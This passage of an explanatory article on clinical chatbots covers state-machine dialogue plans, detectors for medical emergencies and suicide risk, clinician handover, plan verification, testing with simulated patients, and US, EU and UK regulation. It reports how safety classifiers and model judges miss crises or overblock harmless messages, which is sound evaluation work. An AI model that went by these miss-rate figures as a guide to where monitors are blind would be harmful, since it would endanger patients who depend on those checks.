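These contexts belong to a global state machine, and smaller local machines inside it handle particular specialties. To add a specialty, developers write its local machine and connect it to the global one, without changing the rest. This arrangement also suits escalation, because an emergency rule in the global machine applies to every local one.

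Several classifiers determine when the state machine changes state. A readiness estimator, trained on 2,500 medical dialogues, predicts whether the system has asked enough questions to suggest a specialist, with an F1 score of 0.78. A question detector identifies 87% of the messages in which the patient asks something instead of answering.

The emergency detector can miss a dangerous symptom if the patient doesn't mention it and the system doesn't ask about it, because the state machine has no list of compulsory questions. If the conversation closely resembles an earlier one, the system reuses that case's questions. Otherwise GigaChat proposes five, code discards any that are too similar to questions the patient has already heard, and a classifier picks the most relevant.

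### A detector that misses half the emergencies

CLARITY's emergency detector measures which words are prominent in the chat, checks for words on a list of critical terms, and uses GigaChat to assess whether the patient's condition is critical. A trained classifier combines the results into a single score, and the system raises an alarm if the score is above 0.11.

The developers tested the emergency detector on 682 chats, each labelled by three physicians. Precision was 0.72, recall 0.49 and the false-positive rate 0.02. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 dialogues are emergencies, close to the 7% that the paper gives for real use. At the published precision and recall, the detector would catch about 34 emergencies, miss about 36 and raise about 13 false alarms.

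| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| No emergency | 13 | 917 | 930 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The detector misses slightly more emergencies than it catches, although it classifies 95% of the dialogues correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged an emergency would score 93%.

The number of false alarms is less certain because precision falls when emergencies are rarer, and the published rates imply that emergencies made up about 9–10% of the test chats. The 2% false-positive rate gives about 19 false alarms instead of 13. The published rates also imply that the test contained only about 65 emergencies, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 61%.

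The operators chose this threshold to limit the number of alarms. Each one requires an on-call physician to review the case and may require an ambulance. The paper argues that higher recall would double the alerts and overwhelm the staff. But even a perfect detector would raise 70 alarms per 1,000 dialogues, about 50% more than the current 47. Much of the extra work would be treating real emergencies.

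The right threshold for the detector, like the catheter chatbot's confidence threshold, depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the detector's scores were well-calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.11 would be right when a missed emergency was about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio seems low for conditions that can kill within hours.

As a second safeguard, CLARITY gives every user a standard questionnaire about red-flag symptoms. This could make up for the detector's low recall, since it asks about symptoms that patients may not volunteer. But the paper does not report how many emergencies the questionnaire finds. The two safeguards together would catch 95% of emergencies only if the questionnaire found about nine in ten of those that the detector misses.

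The developers also plan a two-stage detector. The first stage would lower the threshold to 0.05 to catch more emergencies. The second would send each flagged case to the language model three times and keep the alarm if at least two of the answers were "urgent". An emergency has to pass both stages, so overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of true alarms that the second stage keeps. To catch 90% of emergencies, each stage would need to keep about 95%. Three answers from the same model also help less than answers from three independent sources, because the model may misread an unusual symptom the same way every time.

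### What the pilot shows

The larger of CLARITY's two pilots covered 55,856 dialogues. About 55% of them ended with a possible diagnosis and a referral. The system flagged 7.4% of the dialogues, roughly 4,100, as critical.

The paper treats this figure as evidence that the detector works, because it resembles the share of urgent cases in emergency departments. But a detector can flag the right number of people and still flag the wrong ones. The figure also conflicts with the test results. If f is the share of dialogues flagged, the share that are real emergencies is

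f × precision / recall = 0.074 × 0.72 / 0.49 ≈ 0.11

At the published rates, about 11% of the dialogues were emergencies, rather than 7%, and the detector missed about 3,100 of them. But if 7% is correct and recall was 0.49, fewer than half of the alarms were genuine. The developers did not follow patients' later health, so it is unclear from the pilot which explanation is right.

The paper also claims that CLARITY "surpasses human-level performance" at choosing the right specialist on the first attempt. The test used 360 staged chats. In half of them, two doctors acted out a case, and in the other half an actor consulted CLARITY. Medical experts then labelled every chat with suitable specialists. CLARITY's first choice matched an expert's 77% of the time, but the paper gives no human score on the same task. A natural comparison would have been how often the experts agreed with one another,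 which could have been calculated from their labels.

The claim about speed is also weak. In the first pilot, in late 2024, consultations took an average of 2 minutes and 13 seconds. The paper compares this with six or seven minutes for a general practitioner, who may also examine the patient. In the same pilot, 31% of users said CLARITY had asked too few questions, so some of the time saved may have come from leaving out useful questions.

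### Suicide risk in indirect language

Keyword rules are especially unreliable for detecting suicide risk because people who are thinking about suicide may hint, joke or use slang, whereas a patient with chest pain usually tries to describe it clearly. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a study of Chinese group chats on Telegram, found that 37.6% of high-risk samples contained only implicit signals, such as metaphors and words that sound like other words. A list of explicit terms would miss all of these. Adding slang to the list helps until users change it, but also flags people who use the same words innocently.

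A trained classifier can learn such patterns from examples. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, a classifier missed 2% of posts about suicidal thoughts, compared with 32.5% for a general language model and 9.1% for the same model after fine-tuning. However, each post was labeled by the Reddit forum it came from, so the classifier may have learned how people write in that forum, which would be less useful in a clinic.

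*MHDash* (2026) found the opposite ranking. In sorting mental-health dialogues by type of concern, fine-tuned classifiers did well on the common types but poorly at detecting suicide attempts. Language models were more consistent, though even the best, GPT-4o-mini, missed 26.3% of cases of suicidal thoughts. Classifiers seem to do best on familiar kinds of text with many training examples, so they may do worse on emergencies, which can be unfamiliar and have few examples.

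A language model used as a judge needs only a description of what to look for. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily that prompts a GPT-type model to look for eight kinds of mental-health crisis. They compared it with two general-purpose filters on simulated messages and on human-written ones from a public collection.

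| Filter | Recall, simulated (%) | False positives, simulated (%) | Recall, human-written (%) | False positives, human-written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0 | 0.8 | 98.2 | 14.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9 | 0.1 | 88.2 | 10.1 |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 75.9 | 24.4 | 90.7 | 11.4 |

The simulated test was easy because about 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and the harmless ones covered subjects such as appointments and insurance. It was also somewhat unfair to the general filters because it included crises they were not designed to detect, such as neglect. On the human-written messages, which concerned only suicide and self-harm, the recall of OpenAI's filter more than doubled.

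Verily's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1% on the second set, which matters a great deal when crises are rare. If 2% of messages describe a crisis, about 72% of its alerts would be correct at the first rate but only 12% at the second, or roughly seven false alarms for every real one. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, conclude that a human should review the alerts.

Small changes in wording can shift this balance even when no numerical threshold changes. When Lyu and colleagues revised the definition of a crisis in their guardrail, its crisis signal flagged far fewer harmless messages. Specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, but recall fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. The finished guardrail and the model judge they compared it with each missed two of the 13 cases that needed a crisis resource, but 13 cases are too few to show which was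 safer. On 50 messages chosen as plainly harmless, the guardrail blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked four.

### Risk that emerges gradually

A detector that reads one message at a time can miss danger that is clear only from the whole conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the message. The model writing the replies used the earlier conversation to interpret the code and offered crisis resources.

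Stamatis and colleagues checked 20,000 real Ash sessions from September and December 2025. A model judge screened them for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the sessions that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases. Even if all 456 sessions that both flagged were genuine, the classifier's recall would be only about 85%. The model writing the replies gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, which is strong evidence for having two separate ways to respond to risk.

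The judge could also have missed cases, so psychologists read another 600 conversations chosen at random. They found six that involved risk, and Ash had given resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues estimate that at most 0.5% of all conversations involve a complete miss. But this rate is low partly because only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk. With six successes out of six, Ash's true success rate in conversations that do involve risk could be as low as 54%.

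Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, measured whether and when a detector detects risk. Their system, from Sword Health, runs a fast classifier on each new message together with the earlier conversation. If the classifier finds possible danger, a reasoning model checks whether it is real or, for example, a figure of speech. Psychologists marked the risky turns in conversations between simulated patients and two models, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B.

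The detector recognised 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky turns. Its first alarm came at the same turn as the psychologists' in 55.3% of risky conversations, one turn late in 14.0%, and at least two turns late in 20.8%. Some of this mismatch reflects uncertainty about when the risk began, since psychologists who marked the same conversation as risky chose the same starting turn only 61.3% of the time. Still, a patient could receive two or more ordinary replies after first showing signs of danger.

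Checking a conversation repeatedly gives a detector more chances to notice risk, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and these errors are independent, about a third of harmless 20-message conversations will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). A per-message false-positive rate is therefore not comparable with CLARITY's, which is calculated per chat.

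Emergencies are easier to detect once the whole conversation is available. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to read each transcript from Sona, a wellness chatbot, after the chat ended. On a separate set of test dialogues, the same judge flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 safe ones. The comparison left out dialogues with weaker warning signs, which are probably the hardest to classify. A check that runs after the chat also can't change how the chatbot responds during it.

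The model writing the replies may also handle gradual disclosure badly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the model it tested seemed to withdraw from users as they revealed more risk factors. This adds to OpenAI's concern about safety behaviour in long chats, because a person may get less engaged replies as their danger grows.

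A scripted question can reveal risk that people never bring up themselves. Sona gives the PHQ-9 as a fixed form that the language model cannot reword or score. Any answer above zero on the question about self-harm or being better off dead raises an alert. In the second phase of the study, this question produced 234 alerts over about a month, while monitoring the conversations produced 50. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully. A system needs both the form and conversation monitoring because each can identify people whom the other misses.

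### Fixed text and guided replies

Once the system detects an emergency, its first message should give instructions that the patient can follow without further questions. In CLARITY's published example, a patient with high blood pressure also reports chest pain or a fast heartbeat and problems with vision. The system tells the patient to call 103, the Russian ambulance number, stay on the line and briefly explain what happened.

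Emergency phone numbers are particularly well suited to fixed text. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate details about them. Code can store the correct number for each country and insert it into the reply, provided the system has the patient's location.

A phone number alone may feel like a dismissal to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. Areias and colleagues use the alarm to change the model's instructions instead of replacing its reply. The new instructions draw on clinical guidelines and tell the model how to ask about safety and offer help. To test them, the researchers continued each conversation with and without the new instructions, starting from the first confirmed alarm. The estimated probability of an appropriate response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat and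 from 28.3% to 87.5% with Qwen3.5-27B.

The large gain for the weaker model suggests that this protection matters less when a model already responds well. The detector wrongly flagged about 15% of safe conversations, and the study did not assess what happened to them afterwards. A sensible combination would insert the emergency instructions as fixed text and let the model write the sentences around them.

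### Handing over to a human

Many designs call for a human to take over at this point but don't specify what happens if nobody answers. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* found no study in its review that defined the triggers, time limits, fallback and response to failure well enough to test. For a patient with chest pain in the fever plan, a usable specification would define who gets the alert, how quickly they must respond, what the program tells the patient in the meantime, and what happens if the alert comes in the middle of the night.

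The Sona study reports the handover to clinicians in unusual detail. In the first phase, in April 2026, clinicians started trying to reach people an average of 11.2 minutes after an alert, but reached only 25 of 81 (31%). In the second phase, in July, they also used text messages and reached 73 of 172 people (42%). Of the 98 successful contacts in that phase, 28 were by text message. However, the two groups had different entry requirements, so the texts may not account for all of the improvement.

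Staffing also left gaps. In the second phase, clinicians were on duty around the clock but only five days a week, and eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. Some people were surprised to get a call, even though the app had warned them, and suggested a clear notice at sign-up that a clinician might phone.

Most alerts did not uncover immediate danger. Of 71 completed follow-up assessments in the second phase, 30 were negative, 40 found some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and one found acute risk. Clinicians had failed to reach that person after the first alert. After another alert a month later, the person replied by text and described a concrete plan, and the local crisis service arranged a welfare check.

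Handover is faster when a human is already in the chat. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied Supportiv, where people talk in small groups with a trained moderator. When a classifier flags a message, the moderator asks directly whether the person wants to die by suicide right now. If the person says yes or can't confirm that they are safe, the moderator sends them to a screen with crisis lines. In 2024, moderators followed up an average of 71 seconds after an alert.

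The company's employees ran this study and used the moderators' own decisions as the final labels, so it doesn't independently measure missed cases. The speed also depends on having a moderator in every group. A clinic that brings in humans only when the software is uncertain could still need many people. In Lyu and colleagues' test on 500 borderline health prompts, 431 conversations had an undetermined fact and would have gone to a human under such a rule.

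### Whether the planned conversation resumes

Designers also have to decide what the chatbot does after it detects an emergency. Supportiv redirects the person out of the group chat. Ash displays a banner with crisis resources and lets the conversation continue. If Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the system monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. The model can therefore go on discussing a past suicide attempt without treating it as a new emergency. But the danger may last much longer than five turns.

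People often return to the chatbot even when clinicians have not reached them. In the first phase of the Sona study, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached had at least one more conversation with Sona. In the second phase, 55 of 99 did. Glasner and colleagues caution that continued use doesn't show that these people were safe. The next conversation may begin before anyone has assessed the risk, so the chatbot should not open with the previous day's breathing exercise as if nothing had happened.

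The program can prevent this by storing the alarm in the record with its date, its reason and whether a human has dealt with it. While the alarm is open, the emergency rule takes priority over the ordinary plan. A clinician can close the alarm after an assessment, and the program can then resume the plan as it would after any other interruption. If a minor false alarm was triggered by a message such as "waiting for this delivery is killing me", one clarifying question may be enough to return to the plan.

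## Writing, testing and approving the dialogue plan

Every rule in a dialogue plan, from the fever threshold to the conditions for closing an alarm, starts as a clinical decision. Guidelines seldom state these decisions precisely enough for a program. A guideline may tell staff to refer patients with "a high temperature" or "signs of infection", and an experienced nurse uses judgment to decide which patients qualify. A program needs a temperature threshold, a list of signs, and a rule for patients who don't own a thermometer.

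### From guideline to steps

Clinicians can start with a plan's outcomes and work backwards. For a fever, they might choose two outcomes, urgent referral and advice on monitoring, and list the facts that decide between them. Each fact becomes a field in the record, each field needs a question, and each threshold becomes a transition condition. Clinicians also have to decide who the plan is for and what happens when an answer is missing or unclear. Engineers can write the code, but choosing a threshold, such as 38°C or 37.8°C, is a medical decision.

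In *Thesis Proposal*, Tayal and Di Eugenio (2025) describe this work for a chatbot that advises people with heart failure about exercise. They and healthcare professionals first limited the plan to patients whose condition restricts their physical activity slightly or not at all, because sicker patients need a doctor's involvement when they exercise. The patient opens the conversation with a question, such as "Can I exercise with heart failure?", and the chatbot then asks what the patient can already do. The plan had 16 paths when the only possible answers were "yes" and "no".

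A patient who says they can walk short distances but have to stop for breath may answer three yes-or-no questions in one sentence. To allow for this, Tayal and Di Eugenio rewrote each path as a sequence of dialogue acts, which are labels for what each turn does, such as asking a question or giving advice. They then generated every version of each sequence with some acts left out, which turned the 16 paths into 1,078 distinct sequences. A path of n acts has 2ⁿ − 1 such versions, including the complete one, so a path of ten acts has 1,023.

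They plan to train a model on these sequences to predict the next act, so nobody has to write 1,078 paths by hand. But the method omits each question from some of the sequences, whether or not the patient has already answered it. The model could learn that a question about chest pain is optional. A safer version would drop a compulsory question only when the record already contains the answer.

The calculations in a guideline belong in code. In 2024 the same group built a chatbot that works out the salt in a patient's food. Its language model, a fine-tuned T5 from 2020, identified the details of the food correctly but gave the right salt value only 2% of the time. Adding external rules for the calculation improved the system's accuracy by 20%. A current model would make far fewer arithmetic errors, but doing the lookup and multiplication in code still takes less computing power and is easier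 to check.

### Why the paths multiply

Suppose a plan contains ten independent yes/no questions, and each answer opens its own branch. The number of paths doubles with each question and reaches 1,024 after the tenth. The author has to place 1,023 questions in the tree (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), and a clinician who reviews one path per minute needs about 17 hours.

Separate modules reduce this work sharply, because the reviewer can examine each one without the others.

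| How the author divides the ten questions | Paths to review |
|---|---|
| One tree of ten | 1,024 |
| Two modules of five | 32 + 32 = 64 |
| Five modules of two | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Ten modules of one | 10 × 2 = 20 |

The catheter project's 30 small machines are an example. Fixing only the questions and the advice, as in the partial scripts for physical activity, reduces the writing further.

Dividing the plan into modules saves work only if the right response in one module doesn't depend on the answers in another. A slight temperature or a sore arm may call for monitoring on its own, but together they could mean an infected catheter. Each module should therefore store its answers in a shared record, and a separate rule should check that record for dangerous combinations.

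Testing every combination of answers to ten yes/no questions would take 1,024 conversations, but six well-chosen ones are enough to cover all four combinations of answers for each of the 45 pairs of questions. These six can miss a problem that appears only when three particular answers coincide, so clinicians still have to name the combinations that worry them.

### Checks that a program can run

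Once the plan is written as a table of steps and transitions, a program can search it for mistakes. This draft of a fever plan contains four mistakes.

| Current step | Transition condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Patient reports a fever | Ask about red flags |
| Start | Patient reports shivering but no fever | Ask for temperature |
| Ask about red flags | Any present | Send to urgent care |
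| Ask about red flags | None present | Ask for temperature |
| Ask for temperature | 38°C or higher | Send to urgent care |
| Ask for temperature | 38°C or lower | Give advice |
| Ask for temperature | No usable reading | Explain how to measure |
| Explain how to measure | Message sent | Check understanding |
| Check understanding | Any reply | Explain how to measure |
| Call the ward | Message sent | End |
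| Send to urgent care | Message sent | End |
| Give advice | Message sent | End |

To find unreachable steps, the program begins at "start", marks every step that "start" has a transition to, and repeats this from each newly marked step until it finds no new ones. "Call the ward" stays unmarked, so no patient can reach it.

A search backward from "end" finds loops with no exit. The program marks every step that can lead to "end". "Explain how to measure" and "check understanding" stay unmarked because they lead only to each other, so a patient without a thermometer would keep receiving the same explanation.

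To find overlapping conditions, the program compares each pair of conditions for leaving the same step and looks for a value that satisfies both. A reading of exactly 38°C satisfies both "38°C or higher" and "38°C or lower", so the patient's safety would depend on which row the code reads first. The same comparison can find gaps, which are values that satisfy no condition. The comparison works only for conditions with an exact meaning. No program can tell in advance whether "the patient seems worried" and "the patient seems ready" overlap.

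The most important check is whether every route to advice includes the red-flag question. The program deletes that question from the graph and searches again from "start". If it can still reach "give advice", some route skips the question. In this draft, a patient who reports shivering goes straight to the temperature question and then to advice.

Three changes repair all four mistakes. The author sends patients with shivering to the red-flag question, changes the first temperature condition to "above 38°C", and lets "check understanding" return to the temperature question once before it leads to "call the ward". With these changes made, deleting the red-flag question cuts off every route to advice. These searches take time roughly in proportion to the number of steps and transitions, so a computer can repeat them after every edit, even on a plan with hundreds of steps.

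The result covers only the moves in the graph. For example, when an answer is unclear, the catheter chatbot leaves its script and uses a retrieval component, which can give advice. If an author draws the scripts but omits that exit, the result will be reassuring but won't describe the actual system. The graph also has to include digressions, cancellations and time-outs.

A system that skips questions with known answers may also properly skip the red-flag question if the patient has already answered it unprompted. The author can attach the requirement to the record instead, so that the dialogue can move to advice only when every red-flag field contains "denied", however the value got there.

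### Misread answers and bad wording

The corrected plan can pass every check on the graph and still send a patient with a dangerous symptom to the advice step. For example, if the program asks about breathlessness and the patient types "no more than usual", a keyword rule finds "no" and records the symptom as "denied".

The model can also write a bad message within a permitted step. At the "send to urgent care" step, it might write, "It could be worth having someone take a look when convenient." The log would record a referral, but the patient wouldn't know it was urgent. Using fixed text for the few most important messages prevents this.

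Wording also matters in standard questionnaires. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* points out that researchers validated questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 with fixed wording, order and answer options. A model that rephrases the questions may change how people answer, so its scores are provisional until someone directly compares the rephrased version with the original.

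One compromise is to have a model rewrite the text before release and a person check the result. *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model adapts each prepared reply to different types of user, for example by translating or simplifying it, and the designer reads and corrects the new versions. This also makes the chatbot faster, since it doesn't need an extra model call for every message. However, the designer has more to read, because 100 replies for five types of user make 500 texts to check.

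### Drawing a plan

The same tool lets people draw a dialogue plan as a diagram of steps, transitions, conditions and intents (the kinds of message a user might send). For each step, the designer chooses a fixed reply, a generated reply or one generated from retrieved documents. A clinical reviewer could therefore see which steps produce text that nobody has read in advance.

The paper's example is a gym assistant that must not recommend leg exercises to a user who is paraplegic. A designer can check the fixed replies before release. For generated replies, the tool puts the user's profile in the prompt and can have a second model check the result, which makes a bad recommendation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The paper's claim of "guaranteeing" suitable advice is therefore only partly true.

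Conrardy and colleagues tested the tool with four people who had technical experience and four who did not. The technical group rated its usability 92.5 out of 100, and the non-technical group 78.75. The tasks took the technical group about 40 minutes and the other group about 43. The researchers had to step in an average of 2.25 times per person in the technical group and 3.75 times in the other. Everyone adapted a finished gym assistant for two types of user, so the pilot doesn't show whether a nurse could write a safe plan from scratch.

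### Learning a plan from conversation logs

A hospital with thousands of recorded calls might prefer to extract the plan from what its nurses already do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts state machines from logs of language-model agents doing jobs such as repairing software or serving customers. The program labels each message with an activity, combines all the logs into one branching tree, and merges the points that follow the same activity. It then drops most transitions that occur only once. On 12 public datasets, it produced machines with 7 to 43 states, usually in well under a second.

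Merging makes the machine compact, but in a clinical plan it could create a dangerous shortcut. Imagine that the logs contain many copies of two safe conversations:

- Start → red flags → temperature → advice
- Start → temperature → red flags → advice

The program merges the two temperature steps because it tracks only the latest activity. The second conversation supplies a move from "start" to "temperature", and the first supplies one from "temperature" to "advice". The learned machine therefore allows a route that skips the red-flag question, although no nurse took it. The deletion check would find this mistake.

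Rare events cause a different problem. A single call in which chest pain led to an ambulance could be the most important one in the logs, but the filter would probably discard that transition as a one-off digression. Even without the filter, a rare move may not be in the data. If a process has r transitions, and each appears in at least a share p of conversations, the number of independent conversations N needed to see them all with probability 1 − δ is at most

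N = (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

If each of the 51 transitions appears in at least 1% of conversations, 693 test conversations are enough to be 95% confident of seeing every transition at least once. If the rarest transition appears in only one conversation in a thousand, the number rises to about 6,900.

Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 result that observed examples alone, however many there are, cannot identify the state machine that produced them, because they never show which moves it forbids. Logs also record only what nurses did, which may differ from what the protocol requires. A learned machine is more useful as a first draft for clinicians to correct, or as a way to find common detours missing from the official plan.

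A state machine built from logs could also help with monitoring. Cho and colleagues score each new log as k/T, where T is the number of activities in the log and k is the number the machine can follow before the first unknown move. On one set of customer-service tasks, a machine built from the logs of four language models could follow each model's logs completely, which suggests that the tasks and tools shaped the order of events more than the choice of model did. In a clinic, a falling score would be a useful warning for a chatbot whose script is only in its prompt. If code controls every move, the score can't fall, and the errors to look for are in the answers and the wording.

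### Simulated patients who cooperate too much

Simulated patients can try thousands of phrasings without exposing anyone to harm, so they are useful after checks on the graph and before tests with people. Tayal and Di Eugenio plan to start with automatic measures, use simulated users to choose the two best versions of their chatbot, and then test those two with older adults. MIT researchers described a similar method at a November 2025 advisory meeting of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they test simulated people in unusual and extreme situations in a laboratory, which avoids using real patients' data.

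Simulated patients comply too readily, as they did in the behavioural activation sessions, and volunteer fewer facts than real patients. A chatbot can do very well with them while hardly using its rules for refusals, contradictions and digressions.

One remedy is to measure transition coverage, the share of transitions that at least one test conversation has used. If simulated patients trigger a branch in 1% of conversations, 100 conversations have a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and 299 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Writing a test case for each branch is faster. These cases can include a patient who refuses to give a temperature, one who answers three questions at once, one who takes back an earlier answer, and one who stops replying after the warning.

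The tester then has to check that the simulated patient followed its instructions. When Tayal's group asked ChatGPT to write whole conversations between patients and educators, it had trouble even keeping to a set number of rounds. The tester can use code to count how often the "uncooperative" patients refused or changed the subject, and compare those rates with logs from real users. If the rates differ widely, the test is a poor guide to how the chatbot will perform with the public.

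### Retesting after a change

Switching to a new base model doesn't change the transition table, so the graph checks remain valid, but it can change any classification, extracted value, judgement or sentence the model produces.

| What changes | Graph checks | Language tests |
|---|---|---|
| A transition or threshold | Repeat | Repeat for the affected steps |
| The wording of a prompt | Still valid | Repeat wherever the system uses that prompt |
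| The base model | Still valid | Repeat all |

Small differences in error rate are hard to detect. Suppose the old model misreads 1% of answers and the new one misreads 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a team needs about 2,300 labelled answers for each model if it uses separate sets. Testing both models on the same answers requires fewer of them and shows which ones the new model misreads.

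*Toward a Living Meta-Framework* warns that companies continuously update the models they offer online, often without notice, so test results may not apply to the system patients are using. A clinic can keep an open-weight model at a fixed version. For other models, the paper recommends recording the version and date of every evaluation, repeating the evaluation after an update, and monitoring the system continuously.

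### How the FDA treats fixed and generated output

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency focuses on devices that could endanger patients if they malfunction. FDA excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and it doesn't currently enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

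This definition depends on a product's purpose and does not distinguish between fixed and generated text. A fully scripted chatbot is a device if its maker claims that it treats depression, while a generative chatbot that offers only general wellness support may not be one. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* that the FDA's January 2026 wellness policy does not specifically address products with AI.

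The evidence a company has to supply depends partly on whether its product uses scripted or generated dialogue. For treatment programs without AI that patients use alongside their usual care, existing rules require software validation, a hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. Generative products also have what the FDA calls "unbounded outputs for a set of inputs", so a reviewer has to judge their text from samples and can't read every sentence, as with a script. In 2024 the agency's advisers suggested measuring how repeatable a system's outputs are, how often they contain made-up information, and how the system performs under stress.

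A reviewer can assess a hybrid system using both kinds of evidence. The company can submit its transition table and the results of the graph checks, along with statistics for the parts that involve language. This evidence doesn't replace a clinical trial, because a plan can be free of logical errors and still not help patients.

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental-health devices, all without AI. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the agency's advisers discussed on November 6, in which a doctor prescribes a therapy app built on a language model to an adult with major depression. The patient has refused other therapy and will use the app alone at home.

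The committee thought such an app could give more people access to treatment. It wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. It also suggested a one-tap button for further help. For trials, members preferred a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and they wanted companies to report how often the app missed a safety problem. They also favoured starting with clinician supervision and reducing it in stages.

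The advisers were much more cautious about selling the app without a prescription. They would consider it only for people with a confirmed diagnosis and mild symptoms. They thought an app that diagnoses people by itself would be more dangerous, since it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts. They were also very uncomfortable with unsupervised use by children.

Speakers disagreed about how tightly to restrict these systems. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, said developers must constrain chatbots or supervise them closely, and must run separate trials of any new therapeutic strategy that emerges. This is a strong argument for a state machine, which can keep a chatbot within the treatment tested in its trial. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who developed the generative chatbot Therabot, warned against rigid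 rules that tie a product to one diagnosis, because many patients have several conditions.

They also discussed products that change after approval. The FDA can accept a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and so avoids a new application for each one. For software that updates itself, the agency would want to know the limits on automatic changes, how the company will track performance, and how it will notify users. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, doubted that anyone could evaluate a constantly changing system, especially with the FDA's limited staff. Jacobson proposed that developers do the testing and the FDA audit their process. Limits on changes are easier to write for a hybrid system, since a company can promise to update the language model without changing the transition table, the thresholds or the emergency text.

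### The FDA's plans in 2026

*Toward a Living Meta-Framework* reports that, weeks after the meeting, the FDA cleared the first software device in which patients interact with a language model. The device has the narrow task of helping patients manage insulin. But in autumn 2026, the trade news site MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both statements could be true if the insulin tool had been cleared but was not yet on sale.

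On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices and asked for comments. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA proposes assessing risk on two scales. The first is how independently a product acts, from giving neutral information, to giving information that directs someone's actions, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

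On these scales, the fever chatbot's instruction to go to urgent care would count as information that directs action, and an error could be grave. Adding a state machine wouldn't change either rating, but it could help the company show that such errors are rare. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that traditional software tests may not be enough for generative systems.

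The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. The FDA intends to use the comments to prepare guidance, so companies in late 2026 still have no final rules written for generative devices.

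### State laws, the EU and the UK

American states have moved faster than the FDA, and in different directions. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* summarises the position in October 2026.

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Maine | AI systems may not deliver therapy |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots must disclose certain information and protect privacy |
| California, New York | Chatbots must detect crises and refer users to help |

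The laws in Rhode Island and Maine date from 2026. A state machine would not exempt a company from a ban on AI therapy, because the model would still be delivering the treatment, even if every step were approved. The structure is more useful in California and New York, where a company can point to an emergency rule that applies at every step and to a fixed referral message. The company would still have to show that its detector finds crises.

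Many of these laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots that people use for emotional support but that companies don't market for it. The strictest rules may therefore apply to specialised products with a reviewed plan, while users can still discuss the same problems with a general chatbot without such a plan.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that qualify as medical devices as high risk. The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is adapting its rules on medical software to AI, and has published principles for good machine-learning practice jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. In the EU, the UK and the United States, a company must first establish whether its chatbot is a medical device. The same product can be a medical device in one country and a wellness tool in another, so a clinic can't assume that approval abroad applies in its own country.

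### Woebot's closure and Wysa's hybrid

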